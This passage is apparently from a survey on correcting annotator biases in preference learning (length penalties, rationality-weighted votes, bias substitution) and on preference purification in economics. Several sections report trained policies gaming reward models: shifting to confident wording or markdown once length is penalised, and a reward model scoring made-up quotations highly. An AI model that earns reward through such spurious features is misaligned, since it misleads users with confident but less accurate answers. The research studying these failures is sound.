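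The formulas suggest that this happens because R-DPO's discount grows with every token, while the annotators' preference for longer responses hardly grows with the difference in length. Ferrara and colleagues found log-odds of 0.91 across all pairs in which one response was at least 1.25 times as long as the other, and 1.05 across pairs in which it was at least three times as long. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the discount is 1 when the responses differ by 200 tokens and 1.5 when they differ by 300. With a discount of 1.5, the policy has to learn a reward of −0.5 for the longer response to match votes with log-odds of 1, which means preferring the shorter one.

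With $\alpha = 0.02$, which Ferrara and colleagues give as R-DPO's published setting, the discount reaches one unit at only 50 tokens. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, and accuracy on pairs of different length fell to 28.7%, close to what a policy would get by always preferring the shorter response. Answers also used more markdown, as some of the pressure moved to formatting. BA-DPO's $\theta$ stops growing once the predicted votes match the real ones, so it is less likely to overshoot.

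A gap near zero still does not prove that BA-DPO corrected for length by the right amount. If longer responses in MultiPref are often better, a policy that ranked responses only by quality would also predict those pairs more accurately, and its gap would be positive. Aiming for zero assumes, as the designer declared at the outset, that the annotators' extra agreement about length is bias. An accuracy of 52% is also barely better than guessing, because most of what the small DPO policy had learned about these annotators' choices was their preference for length, and little else remained once that was removed.

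A reward model, rather than people, judged the quality of the finished models' answers. Among the 8-billion-parameter policies, those with longer answers scored higher, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO. BA-DPO scored 6.1 and DPO 6.5, a difference that might reflect worse answers from BA-DPO or only shorter ones.

Ferrara and colleagues repeated the experiment with markdown as the declared attribute. Annotators favoured markdown about as strongly as length, but DPO barely changed how often the small model used it (from 58% to 62% of answers, less than the uncertainty in the measurement). DPO still opened a gap of 6.6 points, and BA-DPO closed it. A preference can therefore affect how a policy ranks answers without visibly changing what it writes.

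### When a model decides which votes to discount

BA-DPO requires the designer to name an attribute, and it then treats every vote involving that attribute by the same rule. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model assess each vote separately. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter $\rho$:

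$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\rho\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

When $\rho$ is large, people nearly always choose the response with the higher reward. When it is zero, they choose at random, and their votes say nothing about the reward. Researchers usually set $\rho$ to a constant. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommended fitting it to human data for each type of feedback, such as comparisons or demonstrations, and found that this improved reward learning even when people had systematic biases. Horter and colleagues give every vote its own value:

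$$\rho = \sigma\big(k\,(\tau - D)\big)$$

$D$ is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight $\rho$ falls around that threshold. In the main experiment, $\tau$ was 0.40 and $k$ was 30, so $\rho$ drops from close to 1 to close to 0 over a narrow range of $D$. It is 0.95 for a vote with $D = 0.3$, 0.5 at $D = 0.4$, and 0.05 at $D = 0.5$.

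One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three annotators choose the impossible answer and one chooses the correct one, and the judge estimates $D$ at 0.5 for the first three votes and 0.3 for the last. At the start of training, when both answers have the same reward, the three votes together count for 0.14 and the single vote for 0.95. All four labels stay in the record, but the reward model learns to prefer the answer that only one annotator chose.

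Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They simulated the annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. After training on these labels, it did so about 1.7% of the time with a constant $\rho$ and 67.6% of the time with the adjusted $\rho$. Constants of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 worked no better than 1, because a constant changes the scale of the rewards but not which answer gets the higher reward. When the simulated annotators chose the biased answer five times as often as the correct one, the model trained with the adjusted $\rho$ still chose the correct answer 53.5% of the time.

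The improvement depended on how accurately the judge identified the biased answer. For the 21 biases on which it was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a constant $\rho$. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The method also used some knowledge of the correct answers. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those types. They chose $\tau$ and $k$ by how well the resulting reward model separated correct from biased answers on a validation set.

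A smaller experiment on 205 questions compared two kinds of evidence that the judge could use. When the judge assessed only whether a question was likely to provoke a bias, 9.4% of the trained model's answers were correct, about the same as with a constant $\rho$. When the judge assessed the answer the annotator had chosen, 54.6% were correct. The method thus works because it discounts people according to how they voted. Unlike an attention check, it requires the judge to decide which answer is wrong before discounting a vote.

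Discounting the bias is defensible for questions like the one about Linda, because logic determines the correct answer and most annotators would probably accept the correction once they saw the reason. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model determine the truth despite what people explicitly chose. They respond that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

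The formula has no such limit, because it accepts any estimate of $D$. A developer could ask the judge whether an annotator chose the long bread answer because of a bias towards length. A judge biased against summaries could reduce the weight of her vote to almost nothing, while one biased towards filler, as some AI judges are, could leave it at full weight. With BA-DPO, she could at least find out that the designer had declared length a bias and how large the discount was. With the judge, the discount would depend on a model's assessment of her particular choice, which nobody could check because there is no correct answer about the summary.

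## Over-correction and the shift from one bias to another

Even a penalty that anyone can inspect may go wrong in training. At its published strength, R-DPO's length penalty reversed the model's preference for long answers and unintentionally increased its use of markdown.

Lamparth and colleagues, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define such failures by comparing two policies with the same reference model. One policy, $\pi$, trains on the original reward and the other, $\pi'$, on the corrected one. Let $R$ be the true reward, meaning the quality that training is supposed to raise. Let $\phi_j$ be a spurious feature, one that does not itself make a response better, other than the feature the correction targets. Two quantities then describe the outcome:

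$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

$\Delta J$ is the change in true reward, and $\Delta_j$ is the drift in a feature that nobody targeted.

| | No untargeted feature drifts | Some untargeted feature drifts |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| True reward stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
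| True reward falls | Over-correction | Harmful bias substitution |

Bias substitution occurs when a policy that can no longer earn reward from one spurious feature starts earning it from another. For example, a model that gains nothing by padding an answer about bread might start to sound more certain about starch. The new bias is easy to overlook as it grows because the answers do improve overall.

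The taxonomy takes the true reward and the list of spurious features as given, so a designer has to decide what counts as quality before using it.

### Why a test on fixed responses is not enough

A typical correction starts from a fixed set of responses. The designer measures how strongly the reward depends on the targeted feature $\phi$ in that set and subtracts that amount:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

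Here $g$ is the feature's coefficient in a regression of the reward on all the measured features. If the designer tests $r'$ on the same set, the targeted feature's coefficient is zero and the other coefficients are unchanged. The arithmetic guarantees this result, so it can't be used to predict how training will go.

Training then moves the policy towards responses that $r'$ scores highly, which differ from those in the test set. Features that were unrelated in the test set may be correlated in the policy's own answers. If length is correlated with another feature in those answers, rewarding length also promotes that feature, and removing the reward for length removes this side effect, whether it was good or bad.

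In an example adapted from the proof by Lamparth and colleagues, a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, of expressed confidence and of accuracy, but only accuracy matters to readers. The designer removes the point for length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. Four developers then use the corrected reward model to train four reference models, with $\beta = 1$. In the models' own answers, length's correlations with confidence and accuracy vary from model to model, while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If all the features are normally distributed, the correction changes average accuracy by the negative of the correlation between accuracy and length, and average confidence by the negative of the correlation between confidence and length.

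| Correlation of length with accuracy | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Over-correction |

All four developers have the same reward model, correction and test set, so every test on that set gives them the same result. Adding more responses or features to the set, or knowing the true quality of every response in it, would not help, because the set contains no information about how the features are correlated in the answers of the model each developer is about to train.

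A designer can always identify the outcome by measuring $\Delta J$ and every $\Delta_j$ on responses from the two trained policies. The impossibility also has a partial exception. If the test responses come from the reference model, the designer can estimate what training will produce by weighting each response by $e^{r'/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model rarely writes.

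The impossibility result proves that misleading cases exist, but it does not show that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test set, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well the resulting policies performed. Fixed tests are therefore informative, but they cannot guarantee that a correction worked.

Tests that only count correct rankings also can't detect whether a correction has shrunk the differences between rewards while removing a bias. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling $\beta$.

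Lamparth and colleagues also found the gap in a published method, the post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues. They had a small model write 64 answers to each prompt and used five reward models to pick the best, with and without the calibration. Across all prompts together, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model picks among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model the correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14, so a mild preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

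The effects on quality were small and mixed. In comparisons adjusted for length, the answers picked after calibration did slightly worse with two reward models and slightly better with two others. On school mathematics, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The activation-based correction from *One Bias After Another*, a paper that shares three authors with this re-evaluation, improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

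### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution occurs in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

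The researchers tried $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, so at the highest setting an extra 100 tokens reduced the reward by 8 points. They did four 600-step runs at each setting, each with a different random seed. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions for which the model also output a probability that its answer was correct.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
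|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have approved it. But at $\lambda = 8$ the model was wrong more often on open questions, more confident on average, and worse at indicating which of its answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects. At $\lambda = 4$, chance could explain the changes in accuracy and confidence.

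A plausible cause is that models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, which makes answers longer, while reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A length penalty discourages the hedging, and the reward model then gives higher scores to the confident wording that remains.

The experiment gives stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation for it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but only 4 points of the increase came from higher confidence, and the other 15 came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained policy earned more reward by sounding confident. Under their definitions, the result is harmful substitution because confidence rose and accuracy fell, but the penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way. The size of the reduction is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for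 accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

A length penalty could also favour flattery. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. In the training experiment, however, the rate at which models abandoned answers after a user objected did not change significantly.

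### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had worked without replacing one bias with another.

Five of the 30 showed true reward falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the reviewers' own re-evaluation. Twelve others reported that the trained policy or the selected responses had improved, but did not report whether a full set of untargeted features had drifted. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers. None measured how much confidence the answers expressed, although length penalties are likely to affect it.

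The review shows that evidence is missing, not that most corrections fail, and many of the 12 may have worked as intended. Some of the five failures are also open to dispute. When Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on summaries, the penalty lowered its win rate from about 56% to 45% at one setting. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but the reviewers estimate that it was significant. Each setting was trained only once, so neither judgment accounts for variation between runs.

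### When length is quality

Over-correction can also occur when longer answers are better. A user who asks how to bleed a radiator may need every step, and an annotator who picks the longer answer may be choosing the one that mentions turning off the heating first.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods for correcting length bias in reward models. One balances the training data so that length no longer predicts which response wins. The other splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and discards the length part. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. Bu and colleagues say accuracy fell because the methods ignored the legitimate influence of length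 on preferences.

Their own method keeps the length part and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it. They trained a policy with each correction and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of an uncorrected policy, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports the results.

| Correction | Average tokens | Wins against the uncorrected policy | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
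| Balance the training data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| Discard the length part | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Weigh length by prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The policy trained on balanced data wrote much shorter answers than the model it started from, whose answers averaged 198 tokens. A judge that simply favored longer answers would have preferred the uncorrected policy in all three comparisons. The advantage of weighing length by prompt is therefore probably real, although the evidence comes from a single run.

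However, the method learns its weights from annotators' choices, so if annotators overrate length only on certain kinds of prompt, it will keep that bias as if it were a legitimate preference. The doubled failure rate shows that the earlier methods contradicted annotators, but the annotators may not have been right each time.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which develops a length correction, also leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

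A uniform correction for length can raise average true reward and still make answers worse for readers who want detail. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them, extra length is padding and reduces the answer's value by one unit. On the other 20, the reader wants the detail, which adds two units. A model that always writes long answers scores −80 + 40 = −40. Making every answer short brings the total to 0, which counts as success under the taxonomy if no other feature drifts, but the readers who wanted detail lose 40 units. Shortening only the padded answers would bring the total to +40.

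The bias in this example is real, but the uniform correction still wrongs the annotators who chose the longer answer on the 20 questions because it contained something useful. The designer asked them which answer was better and they gave a sound reply, but the designer then discounted their judgement because other people, or they themselves on other questions, had mistaken padding for substance.

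The labels were collected to learn which answers people find better, and the correction discards some of that information. This matters even though nobody promised each label a fixed influence and every training objective gives some labels more weight than others. The correction also disadvantages future users who want detail, and they have no way of knowing that it shortened their answers. A better average does not justify the loss if the designer could have told the two kinds of question apart. If that was not possible, the designer is choosing whom to disadvantage and should disclose that choice.

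### Checks for a correction

Most of the following checks come from Lamparth and colleagues. The last one follows from the finding of Bu and colleagues.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Train a policy with and without the correction, or have the reward model pick the best of many responses, and compare the quality of the results | A fall in true reward |
| In the same responses, measure at least length, confidence and flattery, and preferably formatting and hedging too | Substitution |
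| Judge quality by criteria that differ from the reward model's | Apparent gains that only reflect the reward model's own biases |
| Repeat the comparison with at least two reference models from different families | An outcome that depends on the starting model |
| Fit the correction separately to labels from different sources, such as people and AI judges | An outcome that depends on who supplied the labels |
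| Measure the link between reward and the feature among answers to the same prompt | A bias that disappears only when prompts are pooled |
| Report how widely reward scores vary before and after | A change in scale that rankings cannot detect |
| If true reward does not rise, try weaker versions of the correction | Whether the correction was too strong or removed something useful |
| Report results separately for prompts on which people favour more of the feature | Losses that a better average conceals |

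Preferences differ between datasets, so a correction based on one may not suit another. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which the rule "prefer neutrality over information" matched 58% of the relevant human labels in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

When no weaker version of the correction raises true reward either, the feature probably carries information about quality, or accompanies something that does. This kind of over-correction occurs in the four-developer example, where longer answers are more accurate, so removing any part of the reward for length lowers accuracy.

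Checks on a correction cover only the features the designer measured, so a correction that passes them all may still have shifted the bias to other features. An outside audit of the reward model used in the training experiment found that it rewarded triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials, which few designers would have thought to measure.

The checks also need some measure of true reward. Trivia questions have correct answers, but the only measure for the bread answers is people's judgements, and the designer has to decide which of those to trust.

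## Mistaken preferences and the idea of a true preference

Economists had to decide which judgements to trust when experiments showed that people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Their standard example comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging", or steering people towards better choices without restricting them. A cafeteria sells cream cake and fruit, and a customer called Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter and would pay slightly more for it. The cafeteria's director wants to give Joe what he prefers, but Joe chooses cake on some days and fruit on others.

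Many economists respond that some of these choices are mistakes. They try to reconstruct what Joe would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and judge policies by how well they satisfy this reconstructed preference. This approach is called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) took the name from the philosopher Daniel Hausman and criticised his defence of the approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

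A designer who discounts the label for the long bread answer can use the same reasoning. The full argument has four premises:

1. Something that the chooser regards as irrelevant affected her choice.
2. She has a preference that is free of this influence.
3. Someone else can find out what that preference is.
4. Acting on that preference respects her more than acting on the choice she made.

If all four are true, the correction gives the annotator what she wanted. If only the first is true, the designer knows that something distorted the annotator's choice, but not what she would have chosen instead.

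### Influences that people would disown

Irrelevant influences on choice are easy to find. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. In another experiment, workers ordering free snacks for delivery a week later chose unhealthy ones more often when they ordered in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

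Few people would say that already owning a mug is a good reason to value it twice as highly. But this doesn't show whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the non-owners' $3.12 is too low.

Economists can sometimes use an outside standard to identify a mistaken choice. Energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Economists can safely call this a mistake because anyone buying the same energy would rather pay less for it. There is no such standard for choosing between cake and fruit, or between the two bread answers.

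The bread annotator may also consider length relevant. If she tends to pick whichever answer is on the left of the screen, her choice resembles Joe's, because position is not part of either answer, whereas length is. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a similar distinction about restaurants, where decor that changes how much a customer enjoys a meal is part of what the customer is choosing. Likewise, an annotator who likes a closing summary is choosing the summary. The designer can't declare length irrelevant on her behalf, so the argument applies only if she would agree that length should not have counted.

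### Would a perfect reasoner have a stable preference?

Sunstein and Thaler define bad decisions as ones people would not make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. To test this definition, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all four but otherwise has the same feelings and tastes as Joe, a cafeteria customer. They ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever the cafeteria put the cake.

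SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He also recognises that their positions on the counter are no reason to prefer either one. But he still has to weigh health against pleasure, and neither economics nor the theory of rational choice has a rule for doing so. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he will feel drawn to whichever is at the front, just as Joe does. Following that inclination is not an error, so even perfect reasoning may not give him a preference that is independent of how the food is displayed.

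Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They find no psychological basis for such an agent. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but there is no obvious reason to expect even reflective thinking to produce a consistent ranking of all options by itself, as the inner agent would have to. Reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

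Hausman replied that purification does not require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit if he were not making a mistake.

*'On the Econ within'*, a rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds details to the story. Joe always says that health matters to him, but also that small pleasures matter and that people should not be slaves to their resolutions. Looking at his waistline in a mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had been hungry in the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. He weighs the same considerations in both places and reaches different conclusions.

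Anyone who calls Joe's choice of cake a mistake has to explain why his judgement at the mirror should override it. Asking Joe which situation reveals his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

The rejoinder shows that regret in one setting is weak evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't refute every version of Hausman's example. Suppose Joe disapproves of eating the cake when he is at the mirror, at his desk and even in the queue, reaching for it. We can then call his choice a mistake by his own standards without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to expect people to have preferences that hold across contexts. A particular person may still have such a preference, but whoever makes the correction has to show that they do.

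### Coherence without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck defends purification without making any claim about how people reason. He appeals to structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is hers, but she intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict. On Beck's account, her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. These are the preferences of a hypothetical version of her, so no process inside the actual woman needs to have produced them.

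However, she could also remove the conflict by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Beck accepts that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to the actual one. He suggests choosing between them by using widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health usually is. This is consistent with his view that preferences are evidence of a person's welfare, since other evidence can count too.

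But the correction then no longer rests on the person's own standards alone. For the bread answers, a designer would have to break the tie with a general belief about good writing. If the designer believes that concise answers are better, they are assuming what the annotator's choice gave reason to doubt.

Thoma argues that this kind of gap is common. Even if rationality requires people to have precise and consistent preferences, it does not follow that each person already has one set of precise preferences for an economist to discover. She calls this inference the precision fallacy and illustrates it with a choice between three flats.

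| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Short |
| D | Medium | Short | Long |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who always prefers the flat with more advantages will choose D over C, E over D, and C over E. To be consistent, she has to reverse at least one of these choices. But consistency does not determine which one, and her desires may not either, because she may never have decided how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth.

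Vague standards create a similar problem. In Thoma's example, someone wants tasteful fixtures, but replacing one door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes padding might be indifferent between a 60-word and a 61-word answer about bread, between 61 and 62 words, and so on, yet still prefer 60 words to 180. A program that discounts length needs an exact threshold, such as the 1.5-to-1 ratio that Ferrara and colleagues use, but the annotator's dislike of padding doesn't determine one.

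If economists ignore this vagueness, they may correct choices that were not mistakes and fill the gap with their own values. Thoma observes that discussions of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option. She thinks economists can avoid the fallacy either by leaving the ranking undetermined where the person's attitudes do not settle it, or by openly completing it with some other value and subjecting that choice to democratic control.

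### Correcting stated preferences about health

Even when a person has a settled preference, others can't identify it from choices alone, because choices don't separate preferences from errors. They also need a model of the errors, such as those health economists have built. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. The doctor wants to follow expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But people's answers to such surveys often violate this theory.

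Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a way to correct the answers. Prospect theory describes how people actually choose between risks. It allows for loss aversion, where a loss affects people more than an equal gain, and for probability weighting, where people respond unevenly to changes in probability. For example, the step from a 99% chance to certainty feels larger than the step from 10% to 11%.

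In a common survey question, patients compare living with their condition to a treatment that gives full health with probability $p$ and otherwise causes death. Each patient names the value of $p$ at which she finds the two equally good. If she answers 90%, and full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, then under expected utility theory living with her condition has a value of 0.90.

The correction assumes that she takes her present condition, with value $H$, as her starting point. The treatment then offers a possible gain of $1-H$ and a possible loss of $H$. At her stated probability, the two balance:

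$$w^+(p)\,(1-H) = \lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+\lambda\,w^-(1-p)}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ convert the stated probabilities of gains and losses into the weights that people give them. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, use the weighting function

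$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

An earlier experiment found median values of $\gamma = 0.61$ for gains, $\gamma = 0.69$ for losses and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these values, the 90% chance of full health gets a weight of 0.71 and the 10% chance of death a weight of 0.17. The corrected value of living with the condition is

$$H = \frac{0.71}{0.71 + 2.25 \times 0.17} = 0.65$$

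The correction can reverse a medical decision. Suppose an operation has an 80% chance of restoring full health and a 20% chance of killing the patient, so its expected utility is 0.80. A doctor who uses the uncorrected value of 0.90 will not operate, while one who uses the corrected value of 0.65 will. Yet the patient's answer implied that she would refuse any operation with less than a 90% chance of success.

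The decision to operate also depends on whether the medians, which come from other people's choices, fit her. If she is no more sensitive to losses than to gains, $\lambda$ is 1, the corrected value is 0.81 and the doctor should not operate.

Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made an error. Surveys of this kind give people the exact probabilities, and someone who has just read that a risk is 1% presumably believes it. The formula shows only that she chooses as if she had misjudged the probability. She may just be unwilling to gamble with her life. Thoma adds that corrections based on prospect theory impose a neutral attitude to risk, although people can be cautious without being irrational.

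Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended the correction only when researchers cannot interview people and let them reconsider inconsistent answers. They also conceded that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between two methods of eliciting the same values. This is evidence that prospect theory describes the answers well, but the methods could also agree because the correction removed from both something that patients care about.

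Infante and colleagues suggest calling such a correction regularisation. The doctor needs consistent numbers and adjusts the patient's answers to fit a model, without claiming to have found her real preference or corrected her mistake. This justification is more modest, and it leaves the doctor responsible for the choice of model.

Changing the question may work better than correcting the answers. The 2005 study gave 65 economics students five kinds of question about health risks. Correcting the answers with prospect theory made them more consistent when one option was certain. When both options were risky, the researchers found no violations of expected utility theory, so the correction brought no improvement. Someone who wants expected-utility values could therefore ask people to compare two risky treatments, without having to estimate their loss aversion.

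### Imposing rules that people accept

Corrections have a stronger justification when they enforce a rule that the chooser accepts. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues that people are fairly good at defining rules of rational choice but bad at following them. One such rule is transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The paper cites studies in which people agreed with this rule but still broke it, especially when they had many options. Rodemann and colleagues attribute these mistakes mostly to people losing track, and see no reason for an AI system to imitate them.

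Breaking the rule can also cost money. The flat-hunter who prefers D to C, E to D and C to E might pay a fee for each exchange and end up with the flat she started with. But this danger does not show that everyone needs a complete ranking because, as Infante and colleagues point out, someone who never exchanges anything cannot lose money this way, even if she has no consistent ranking.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend a procedure that prevents circular preferences. After each answer, a program works out which other preferences follow by transitivity, and the interviewer never asks about those pairs. For the flat-hunter, the result of this procedure depends on which questions come first.

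| Questions and answers | Preference inferred without asking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C or D? D. Then D or E? E. | E over C | E, D, C |
| D or E? E. Then E or C? C. | C over D | C, E, D |
| E or C? C. Then C or D? D. | D over E | D, C, E |

All three rankings are transitive, and in each case the inferred preference is the opposite of what she would have said. The procedure reduces the number of questions needed when people have a settled ranking, but when they don't, it hides their contradictions.

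Reward models also impose transitivity. This is another form of regularisation, so votes that do not fit the model are not necessarily errors.

The statistician Leonard Savage used a rule of rationality to correct himself. He preferred \$500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$2,500,000, an 89% chance of \$500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of \$2,500,000 to an 11% chance of \$500,000. Together, these preferences violate the theory of rational choice that Savage defended.

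Savage rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. He noticed that, within each pair of options, 89 tickets paid the same prize whichever option he chose, and that the other 11 presented the same choice in both pairs. He decided that he preferred the \$500,000 on those 11 tickets, and reversed his second choice.

Savage accepted the rule, understood what it required and decided which choice to change. Infante and colleagues note that nothing makes his solution the only correct one. Someone else could have kept the second choice and reversed the first. Anyone correcting Savage's answers for him would have known that they were inconsistent, but not which one he would change.

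### Preferences with better information

The same questions arise when developers decide what an AI system should aim at. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several aims. A system could follow a person's instructions, her intentions or the preferences that her behaviour reveals. It could also do what she would want if she were rational and informed, what is in her interest, or what morality requires. Training on preference labels comes closest to following revealed preferences. Correcting the labels for errors moves the aim towards informed preferences.

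Gabriel sees the appeal of informed preferences. People choose badly when they lack information or reason poorly, and a system that corrected for this might come closer to what they really want. But its designers would have to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the choices they observe, so they could no longer claim to be learning only from behaviour.

This correction is easiest to defend when the missing information is a fact. If an annotator wanted an accurate explanation and chose an answer about bread because she believed its false claim about starch, the designer can justify the correction by her own aim. In the original example, no such fact is missing, and two fully informed annotators could still disagree about the summary.

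Gabriel also points out that informed and rational people can want things that harm themselves or others. Any limit on such preferences needs a justification other than correcting mistakes.

Whether acting on a reconstructed preference respects a person depends partly on whether that preference is hers. According to *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025), preference-based theories of welfare hold that people are well off to the extent that their own preferences are satisfied. On such a theory, if a designer fills the gaps in an annotator's preferences with his own taste for brevity, satisfying the resulting preferences is not clearly good for her.

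Even a correct reconstruction may not justify intervening. Hausman supports purification as a way to measure welfare but has reservations about nudges, because steering people by their psychological weaknesses gives them less control over their choices than persuading them would. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices vary with context might still want those acting for them to respect those choices. *The view from manywhere* proposes that economists pay less attention to a person's welfare and more to her ability to confront her own conflicting judgements. On this view, showing Joe both of his judgements would be better than picking one for him.

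### What the chooser's own standards support

These objections still allow a limited kind of correction. A designer can correct an annotator's choice if the annotator would, by her own standards, reject the influence behind it, and if those standards also determine what she would have chosen without it. If she would reject the influence but her standards don't determine what she would have chosen instead, the designer can stop treating the choice as evidence of her preference, but has no basis for recording the opposite preference. If she would defend the influence, her choice is not a mistake of this kind.

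To apply this rule, designers need to know why a choice varied. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that whether economists may correct a context-dependent choice depends on what in the person's decision-making caused it. A correction might be justified if the person wasn't paying attention, but not if they hadn't resolved a conflict between health and pleasure.

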